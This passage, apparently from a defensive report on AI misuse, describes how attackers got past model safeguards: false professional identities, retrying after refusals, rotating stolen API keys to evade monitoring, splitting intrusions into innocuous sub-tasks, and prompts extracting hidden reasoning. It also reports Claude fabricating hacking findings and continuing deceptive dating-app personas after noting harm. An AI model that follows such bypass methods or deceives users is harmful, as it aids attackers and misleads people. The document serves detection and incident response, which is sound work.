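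He also used Gemini to guess how people might vary their old passwords. He obtained working passwords for 29 administrator accounts on WordPress websites, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. But the planned cryptocurrency fraud collapsed before it earned much, and a chatbot he had built for his followers was not working when Trend Micro examined it.

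The channel had existed for more than four and a half years before he started using AI, so if it grew at all steadily, most of its 17,000 subscribers joined before then and were not a result of the jailbreak, as Trend Micro presents them. Writing in Russian may have helped him get past Gemini's safeguards, as Trend Micro also argues, but nobody tried the same requests in English. The logs are much better evidence of how much work one person could get through. The work on servers, posts, passwords and software repairs would normally have needed several people with different skills.

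He paid almost nothing for the model because he used 73 API keys, most or all of them probably stolen. An API key is a long password that gives a program access to a model and charges the use to the key's owner. In the same long session, he pasted in 40 keys, and Gemini tested them and wrote a program that used each in turn, with an hour between uses.

To Google, one man could therefore have looked like dozens of customers, each sending a small part of the traffic. An investigator who counted accounts might have reported a large coordinated group. Suspending the accounts would have cut off the victims whose keys he was using, while he moved on to other keys. Linking the requests would have worked better, because every session began with the same memory file and unfinished tasks continued from one key to the next.

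### From a tutorial to a product

Bandcampro used his jailbreak for his own schemes, while another Russian speaker, known as Trim, shared his methods for free and then built a product on them. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, describes Trim's activity on a Russian-language crime forum.

Trim's first post described six ways to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Maor dates it to March 13, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives March 31. Some methods used a false professional identity and worked up to the real request slowly. In another, after a refusal, the user started again with an innocent excuse for the interruption and a milder version of the question. Trim said this worked 90% of the time, but he was trying to build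 a reputation on the forum and published no test results. For requests that Claude still refused, he recommended other models, including one with its restrictions removed that readers could run on a rented server.

On June 21 Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, which scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. It combines 14 ordinary scanning tools with two AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 follows up serious flaws, and the Chinese model GLM-5 writes reports on how to exploit them. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners to help make money from the tool. Maor calls it a commercial platform but doesn't say how many buyers or victims it had, so there may have been very few of either. Maor also doesn't compare the tool with the 14 scanners on their own, so it is unclear how much the jailbroken Claude adds.

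Trim also advertised that Claude's instructions in the tool came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Maor considers the leak enormously important because the system prompt is the main source of the model's prohibitions. That seems wrong, since Anthropic has other safeguards and regularly publishes system prompts itself. The leaked prompt may have been more useful to Trim as advertising, because Fable 5 was in the news and nobody could use it that week.

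Maor concludes that Trim represents a broader trend, but the evidence from the forum is limited to quick interest in the March post and a detailed reply from one user who confirmed the methods. This response to one seller shows that a market could develop, but not how large it is.

Still, the two things Trim offered would spread in different ways, and a provider would have trouble counting the people behind either of them:

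| What the attacker does | People involved | What the provider would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Bandcampro rotates stolen keys | One | Dozens of apparently separate customers |
| Trim's readers copy the tutorial | Unknown | Unconnected accounts using similar methods |
| Trim's testers use the scanner | Up to 50 at first, then unknown | Perhaps one account probing many unrelated websites |

The last row assumes that the scanner sends its requests through Trim's own access to Claude. This fits Maor's report that Trim bought a Claude key for $4 from an unofficial reseller and built the tool on it. If so, Anthropic could interrupt the scanner for all its users by closing one account, at least until Trim bought another key. Closing one account wouldn't stop the tutorial's readers, who have their own accounts and no longer need Trim.

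## Case reports of coordinated campaigns

Bandcampro and Trim each worked alone, but organised groups also use stolen keys and false job titles, often on a much larger scale. Most published accounts of these groups come from the companies whose models they used. In the largest campaigns so far, businesses were trying to copy a model, and most of their questions were harmless.

### A daily competition on 4chan

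In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced them to the message board 4chan. According to CBS News, users there made a "game" of getting lewd or violent pictures of famous women out of image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft Designer. Bloomberg News' *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* describes daily competitions, held for weeks, to find words that would get past the filters. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) calls the link to the Swift images probable.

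Nobody seems to have given orders, but the participants agreed on an aim and passed on what worked. That makes them closer to a coordinated campaign than 300 strangers pasting the same script would be. A provider would have had trouble noticing the coordination, because the thread that connected the participants was on 4chan and the provider's own records would have contained separate accounts trying different wordings for different celebrities.

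The group was exposed because its images spread so widely. They moved from 4chan to Telegram and then to X, where one stayed up for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views, according to OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge* (2024). X blocked all searches for Swift. The news reports give no count of participants or prompts.

A Graphika analyst said the participants saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'", so each filter repair gave them something new to compete over. But the group posted its winning phrases in public, so a provider watching the forum could have blocked each day's phrases soon after they appeared.

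### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that sold access to AI image generators. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed prohibited content generated with some customers' API keys and found that the keys were stolen. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group took keys from several businesses, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and generated thousands of harmful images.

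Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group divided its labour. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels. Users then made the images, many of which were sexual and showed celebrities. Users needed no technical skill, because the software attached a stolen key to each request.

The product was designed partly to get past the safeguards. According to the complaint, the software tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting risky prompts and reported when a filter had rejected one. The group could then work out by trial and error which wordings would pass. Clear notices that a filter has blocked a request can therefore help groups like this one as well as honest customers.

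Microsoft doesn't say how many users there were in total. Someone who wrote to its lawyers claimed that one of the group's servers had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspects that several of the people who wrote in were group members trying to blame each other. Three of the users it sued don't appear to have made anything prohibited. They may simply have wanted cheap access, so a customer of a stolen-key service isn't necessarily a jailbreaker.

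Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website that the group depended on. Members quarreled and speculated about who would be named, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft presents the members' reaction as evidence of deterrence. The reaction does suggest that the lawsuit frightened them, but they could start again under new names.

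### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

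The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that split each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made findings up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

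The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. That is too fast for a person typing, but a legitimate company's coding agents can easily match that rate, so speed alone can't have identified the group. Anthropic doesn't say what did, or how many accounts were involved.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Banning accounts one at a time can warn a group that someone is investigating, but waiting until it understood the whole operation would have given the spies more time inside their victims' networks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group returned.

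MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". The entry seems to follow Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

By September 2026 Anthropic had found criminals and political activists working in much the same way, some of them with freely downloadable software. Investigators can therefore no longer assume that a government is behind a break-in divided among many AI agents.

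### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) compares the accusations against Chinese companies with standard industry practice. Anthropic and Google object when someone distils their models without permission, which their terms forbid.

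Most of this harvesting needs no jailbreak, because requests to write code or analyse a table are allowed. Harvesters do need to get past a safeguard to obtain the model's full reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer. This reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how to reach the answer. Providers usually show customers only a summary, so harvesters look for prompts that make the model write out the reasoning in full.

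*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns that each method it lists also has harmless uses. A student might ask to see every step of a calculation, for example.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning in the user's own language. The prompts covered many kinds of task, which suggested to Google that somebody wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It doesn't name a culprit or say how many accounts were involved, but it attributes attacks of this kind to private companies and researchers around the world.

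Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the prompts as a single session. If so, the campaign was probably much easier to notice than one spread over thousands of accounts. The article also calls Google's report a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Eleven days after Google's report, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it accused seven, including the original three. These are the totals from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

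| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
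| SenseTime | Not accused | No total |

If Anthropic's attribution is right, the February bans and publicity didn't stop the three original companies. But the table doesn't show how fast the harvesting grew, because the periods differ, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, and some of the later totals include a different activity, companies passing their own customers' questions to Claude.

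The February report gives more detail on how Anthropic linked the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers through request metadata. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as a group, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

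A viral post couldn't explain the shared payment methods. The data that matched Moonshot's staff suggest those people were involved but don't show who approved the work. A few curious employees could hardly have produced 3.4 million exchanges by hand, but one team using a program could have done so without the company's leaders knowing.

Volume per account was a poor sign of coordination. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which a keen programmer could reach in a few weeks. Xiaomi's campaign averaged only about 13 requests per account per day. A monitor looking for unusually busy accounts would have missed most of these.

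DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations or to reporters' requests for comment when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic's September report doesn't quote a reply from any of the seven.

### A trial of 12,000 requests

A laboratory that Anthropic doesn't name tested ways to extract Claude's reasoning by sending more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the laboratory then used those in a larger attack.

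If 12 of the 12,000 techniques worked (Anthropic gives no figure), an ordinary report on this trial would have shown a reassuring attack success rate of 0.1%, even though the laboratory would have had 12 reliable ways to get what it wanted. The later attack might also have set off few alerts, because the laboratory no longer needed to use techniques that failed.

The best time to catch such a group is therefore during the trial, when the variety of its attempts makes it easier to recognise, although a researcher testing the model would produce the same pattern. The few attempts that succeeded matter most to the defender, because staff who find them and search later traffic for the same techniques may recognise the larger attack even when it comes from new accounts.

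### Alibaba's second pool of accounts

Anthropic calls the Alibaba campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured. It says operators affiliated with Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. The operators then turned the results into training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. They mostly sought help with software engineering and long tasks in which a model uses tools.

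At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. That rate would be remarkable for one person, but a large retailer's assistant could send far more through a single business account.

The accounts came in two main pools. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts and used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Each of these weakens a signal investigators rely on. Virtual cards, for example, make it much easier to give every account separate payment details.

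When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The ban may have raised Alibaba's costs, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the interruption lasted. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can close them together.

Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies bought access from the same resellers. Shared payment cards and network addresses might correctly show that one business controlled all the accounts, but that business could be the reseller. An investigator who relied only on this evidence would have counted three separate campaigns as one.

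The fixed instruction could have helped separate them. Once investigators find unusual text in one account, they can search for it in every other account, including those in a replacement pool. Anthropic doesn't say whether it tracked Alibaba this way. It also doesn't explain how it knows that the answers went into three particular versions of Qwen, though Alibaba also used Claude to build some of its training systems, which may have let Anthropic see those systems.

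### Real customers in the traffic

Some companies collected Claude's answers to their customers' requests instead of writing their own prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own Kimi model's. It did this almost 300,000 times in ten days, through a network of 5,380 accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to recover Claude's reasoning for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude afterwards, but doesn't seem to have shown the customers the results.

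This traffic is harder to recognise than a list of invented exercises because it consists of real people's varied questions. It also exposes what they submit. One Moonshot user, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. A request forwarded by DeepSeek contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was forwarding their requests.

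Other companies could get Claude's answers without using Claude themselves. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other apps. Banning accounts can't recover conversations that have already been sold. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations of the reseller's customers.

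Stronger safeguards sometimes led attackers to switch to other models. Zhipu first tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which became the main target. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

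Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 new API accounts can't alter the earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal more. Accounts that look like resellers may have to verify their identity. Google can degrade its own models' answers so that a model trained on them performs worse. These measures are promising because they don't depend on catching every account, but neither company has published figures on how well they work.

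### Stolen keys and account resellers

An attacker with a stolen API key can use a model for free, sell the key, and hide their identity, since the provider sees the activity under the owner's name. Many owners expose their keys by accident, in public code, phone apps or website chatbots. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described software that combines many accounts into one service, which can hide individual users from safety monitoring. The group also found attackers trying to use a script that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them.

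One group that Anthropic investigated resold cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their real Claude logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers. Another group tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys, then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted an unreleased Claude model but never got one.

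Because accounts can be resold, the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people using them. In one case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared a Claude account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model in a few days. One of them wrote a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. In another case, an advertising company used one account to write articles for about 70 fake news websites, which more than 250 fake commenters promoted on X. Anthropic connected the websites through their shared hosting, which a business would not have seen if it looked only at its chat logs.

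Resellers also recover quickly from bans. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts connected to a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries it doesn't serve. The operator returned within days and was using new identities within weeks. The platform also began sending more permissive models the biology questions that Claude might refuse, which to Anthropic would have looked like fewer people asking dangerous questions.

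### The dating apps

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users for messages and matches. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

The studio included real people in the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. It paid them for messages, video calls and social media follows, and this contact reassured users who had begun to doubt that anyone was real. A different company's model suggested replies for these workers, and a third company's model made profile pictures. None of the three providers would have seen all of the operation.

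Jailbreaks played almost no part. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and it stayed in character in effectively every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users described serious illness or distress, but continued.

Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange. That is fair about the charges and the advertising, but the studio had also told Claude never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. These instructions are a warning sign but not proof, because a user who knows that a companion is artificial may still want it to stay in character. Telling deception from role-play required checking how the studio advertised its apps.

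Anthropic doesn't specify what first exposed the network, but says nearly all the accounts had links to Chinese reseller networks, which its general checks for fake accounts often catch. It banned the studio's accounts, including those of individual employees, and passed information to Apple, Google and other AI companies.

### A hacktivist behind other people's keys

A French-speaking political activist used Claude in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media organisations and think-tanks. The activist worked alone and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. A program searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked and rotated between them, so that the requests blended in with those of each key's owner.

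The attacks reached at least 14 of 42 targets. In one, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist combined stolen data with earlier leaks in a search engine, and published services on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement.

Anthropic doesn't say how many keys or requests were involved, how it discovered the campaign, or whether the activist tried to return, and it doesn't mention any jailbreak. The case still shows why a monitor that compares each account with its own past can fail. If an activist uses the key of a retailer with a million conversations a week, a few thousand extra requests barely change the total.

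The subject of the requests is more revealing. If questions about breaking into websites suddenly come in on a pool shop's API key, someone else is probably using it. The shop may also notice a higher bill, or requests in the provider's records that are missing from its own logs. It should then cancel the key and issue a new one, because blocking its customers wouldn't stop the requests.

### How far to trust company reports

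Most of these accounts come from a company describing an attack on its own service. They differ in how much an outsider can check:

| Case | Main source | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan competition | Graphika, an outside firm | Public posts and the spread of the images |
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft, in a court filing | Names, websites and publicly available code |
| Espionage | Anthropic | Almost nothing, since the report lists no network addresses |
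| Distillation | Google and Anthropic | Little beyond the dates of public releases |
| Dating apps | Anthropic | App names, web addresses and one network address |
| Hacktivist | Anthropic | Network addresses and websites |

The companies have good reasons to keep the rest private. Publishing the exact signals would show attackers what to change, and the logs contain other people's conversations. But without those data, outsiders cannot test whether two accounts belonged together. No company reports how many accounts it linked by mistake. If Anthropic wrongly included 1% of the 24,000 accounts it linked in February, about 240 customers lost access for something they had not done.

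Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions. The accused laboratories are its competitors, and Anthropic argued in its February report that their success depends partly on American models, which it said strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. That doesn't make the accusations false, and Anthropic says that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. Google's report supports the claim that people try to copy models in this way, but it isn't evidence of what Alibaba or DeepSeek did.

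Anthropic's claims deserve more trust when they embarrass the company. It had little to gain from admitting that Claude helped break into government agencies, that a banned operator returned within days, or that its model kept flirting with people who had just described a serious illness.

These cases are a limited guide to ordinary misuse. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel activity and that these cases aren't typical. The reports also include only campaigns that were detected. A group whose accounts never shared a payment method or sent an unusual instruction would be missing, so the signals that exposed the known campaigns may work less well against unknown ones.

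None of the companies describes an organised group attacking a shop's or a bank's own assistant. The dating apps and the chatbots that secretly passed questions to Claude did involve customer-facing assistants, but in both cases the business was deceiving its customers.

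## Severity scales and incident procedures

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft scale modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

Security teams rank flaws because they can't fix them all at once, and the same is true of jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Safeguards are still worth having, since some of the remaining jailbreaks may take months to find, but someone will always have to decide which jailbreaks matter.

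### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. To find the level, assessors score the jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

| Axis | What assessors judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
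| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools do the same job | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
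| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly so |

Two of the axes concern expertise and are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the attacker needs to know about prompting AI models. A jailbreak that helps expert hackers a great deal, but only after a skilled prompter has spent days on it, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers capability gain, because if only one answer in 20 works and it takes an expert to recognise it, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

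If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Even a widely known technique that works every time on every kind of request therefore gets the lowest level if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

Assessors may raise the level that the sum gives them, but not lower it. According to Anthropic, they might raise it because the model produced something dangerous enough to need a response in its own right, the provider has no quick fix, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with another unfixed one. The ban on lowering makes it harder for a provider to argue away an embarrassing result, although a provider that does its own scoring could still score each axis too low.

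Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been well above zero, and the assessors would have gone on to score the other axes. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is therefore zero.

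A technique that could find only Log4Shell would have scored zero for breadth, even in 2021, when the flaw was new. Assessors could still have raised the technique's level, because Anthropic counts a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

The example also implies that levels go out of date. A jailbreak may help attackers a lot in January and hardly at all by June, once a free model can do the same work. It can also quickly become more serious if somebody posts it. The ban on lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment, since otherwise no jailbreak could drop to zero as Log4Shell does. A business that receives a CJS level from its provider should ask when the assessment took place.

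### Later proposals and a rival score

Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's axes, so the Forum may have built on the July draft. Still, businesses shouldn't assume the two systems give the same levels. Anthropic seems to use its scale's vocabulary when it says it had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. Examples of other companies grading a real jailbreak with Anthropic's scale are hard to find.

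The security group 0DIN uses a different formula, which 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × danger)

Here "vendors" is the share of tested vendors that the technique works on, and "models" is the share of tested models it works on. The other two terms measure how many subjects the technique covers and how dangerous its outputs are. A technique that worked on two of five vendors and four of ten models, with 0.5 for subjects and 0.8 for danger, would score 5.5.

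0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so a technique that made every model explain Log4Shell might score well. It also deducts up to about a third of the score if a technique works on only one company's model, however much damage that model could do. The score would help someone who needs to know which other providers to warn, but it would have been less useful to the officials who had to decide whether the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers anything new.

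### What the scale leaves out for a retailer

The draft scale covers only cyberattacks, so it has no level for a case where a retailer's assistant gives a customer a poison recipe. The classifiers it was written to accompany also don't cover fraud and scams without malware, though a retailer is much more likely to encounter a scammer than someone looking for new flaws in logging software.

The scale also doesn't cover what the assistant can do. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is completely different from using the same jailbreak on a model that can act on a company's live systems. Even among customer service assistants, one that can issue refunds is a riskier target than one that can only talk about them.

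CVSS has had the same weakness for two decades. Many organisations used its base score to decide what to fix first, without considering whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether attackers could reach it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, and predicts that most organisations will again ignore their own circumstances when they score jailbreaks. Its author helped to found the competing AI Vulnerability Scoring System and recommends it as the natural place for a jailbreak scale. The criticism is still convincing, because only the deployer has the information it calls for.

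A jailbreak's level also doesn't depend on how many people use it or whether they are working together. Discoverability measures how easily attackers could obtain a technique, so one posted on a forum gets the top score whether five people copy it or 5,000 do. A criminal group's private technique could even score lower than one published by hobbyists. The retailer therefore needs to assess the technique and the people using it separately.

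### Microsoft's and OpenAI's procedures

Under Microsoft's guidance for AI incidents, responders spend the first hour blocking known bad inputs, switching on filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours they extend the block to variants, using automated analysis because there are too many for people to read. Repairing the classifier or the model takes days or weeks. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage because a model that refuses a prompt in one test may still answer it later.

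On its security blog, Microsoft tells responders to start containing the harm before they investigate it, then to do both in parallel. It says lists of blocked phrases are useful in an emergency but a "losing proposition" as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt. It also recommends rotating the staff who read disturbing material and putting one person in charge, not necessarily the best technical expert.

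OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document on how the company meets its legal obligations, describes an internal incident plan. Under the plan, staff decide whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the right teams. Investigators then establish the root cause, scope and impact, and the company considers whether it has to report the incident. The framework gives no deadlines for these steps and no severity levels for incidents.

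The most useful part for the retailer is OpenAI's list of ways to learn about an incident, which includes automated monitoring, employees, customer complaints, regulators, the press and activity on other platforms. A support ticket or a screenshot on social media may be the first sign of a jailbreak that sets off no alert, so customer service staff need to know whom to tell.

Neither company explains how to decide whether several accounts are part of the same campaign, or how the response should change if they are. This omission matters when two incidents look the same in the weekly figures.

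### Two weeks with 6,545 alerts

Suppose the big retailer, which normally gets about 5,945 alerts a week, has two weeks like these:

| | Viral week | Linked week |
|---|---|---|
| Total alerts | 6,545 | 6,545 |
| Extra alerts | 600 | 600 |
| Accounts behind the extra alerts | 520 | 40 |
| Timing | Mostly Saturday night and Sunday | Spread over all seven days |
| Extra attempts that reached the model | 150 | 150 |
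| Subject | Making a toxic gas from cleaning products | Writing messages in the retailer's name |

### The viral week

The hourly alert count jumps on Saturday evening, and the alerts contain the same long role-play script. The person on duty first saves the system prompt, model version and filter settings, which takes a minute and preserves a record of the conditions during the attempts. They can then block the script right away, before knowing whether it ever worked, because no customer has a good reason to paste it into a shopping assistant.

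Next, staff have to confirm whether the assistant gave any harmful answers. Reading all 150 unblocked conversations at two minutes each would take five hours. If nine of them contain usable instructions and staff read in random order, they will on average find the first after about 15 conversations, or half an hour. An employee who knows the products should check that answer.

Staff then try to reproduce the result on a private copy of the assistant with the saved settings. The script worked in nine of 150 attempts, or 6%, so a few failures mean very little. Twenty independent tries would give a 71% chance of seeing the problem, and 50 would give about 95%. After the repair, 50 refusals in a row would be unlikely if the script still worked 6% of the time. Staff should tell the provider before they start, since some, such as OpenAI, can cut off an organisation that keeps sending high-risk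 requests.

The severity is moderate. The script adds little to what a poisoner could already learn, because anyone can find out which cleaning products are dangerous together, and much of this information is on the warning labels. But more than 500 people have the script, and some might try the instructions at home out of curiosity. Microsoft's advice to consider who is affected works better here than a scale designed for hacking. The retailer could send a plain safety warning to the nine customers who received instructions.

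Staff find the script on a forum, where it was posted shortly before the first alert. The post explains the wording and the timing, and the only other links between the accounts are a few shared household cards, so staff leave the 520 accounts open. If a customer asked how to poison a particular person, the retailer should treat that as a separate case and call the police.

On Sunday, staff extend the block to reworded versions and limit the assistant to the official safety sheet when a customer asks about mixing products. They send the provider the script, several variants and the nine answers so that it can update its classifier and check whether other businesses have the same problem. The retailer keeps watching until new copies of the script stop getting through, then adds the script to the tests it runs before every change to the assistant.

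### The linked week

In the linked week, 600 alerts spread over seven days add fewer than four an hour to the usual 35, so no hour stands out. The retailer notices only when someone counts alerts by account. Most flagged customers have one or two, but 40 have about 15 each.

Confirming the harm is also harder. The accounts disguise their requests in many different ways, which is why the classifier keeps flagging them, but each answer looks innocent on its own. One account gets a polite notice about a delayed parcel, and another gets a page that asks shoppers to confirm their details. Together, the answers form a kit for stealing passwords from the retailer's customers. Staff have to read the accounts' full histories in date order, including conversations that raised no alert, to see how much of the kit the assistant has supplied.

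The team should replay the whole sequence of requests to find out which missing parts the assistant would still provide, because replaying any one request would produce another harmless-looking answer. The severity is high because the likely victims are thousands of shoppers who never used the assistant. The scheme would still have no level on Anthropic's scale, since it involves fraud without malware.

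Payment tokens connect 34 of the 40 accounts to five cards. Several of the 34 also paste text that the assistant wrote for another account, which a viral post couldn't explain. The other six accounts belong to students in a shared house who wanted a discount code. The students had set off as many alerts as the fraudsters, so a rule that suspended every account with 15 alerts would have suspended the students too.

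The advice to stop the harm first now has a drawback, because suspending accounts one by one would warn the group. As a compromise, the retailer could stop the assistant from writing messages in the retailer's name for any customer. This removes what the group wants without revealing which accounts are under suspicion, and few honest shoppers will miss the feature. Staff can then take a fixed time, perhaps a day, to trace the network before they suspend all 34 accounts together. If shoppers are already receiving fake messages, the retailer should suspend the accounts it knows about immediately and accept that it may miss others.

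The notice to the group shouldn't mention the cards, because its members would then know what to change. The 34 still need a way to appeal, in case one of them is a customer whose card somebody stole.

The retailer needs more from the provider than it did in the viral week. It should send account identifiers and request times as well as examples of the technique, and ask whether the same group is using other businesses' assistants. It should also ask the provider to preserve its records, which the provider may otherwise delete after 30 days. The police, the payment company and the hosts of any fake websites may be able to do things that neither the retailer nor the provider can.

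After the suspensions, the retailer should expect the group to return. It can check new accounts for the card tokens, the phrases that passed between accounts and the unfinished parts of the kit, for as long as privacy law allows it to keep that data. A fall in the number of attempts was a sensible reason to close the case in the viral week, but here it might only mean that the group has become more careful.

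### Reporting duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The retailer has no duty under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act in either week, because both laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful models. Whether the provider has a duty depends on what counts as a critical safety incident.

As enacted in 2025, SB 53 lists four kinds:

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury
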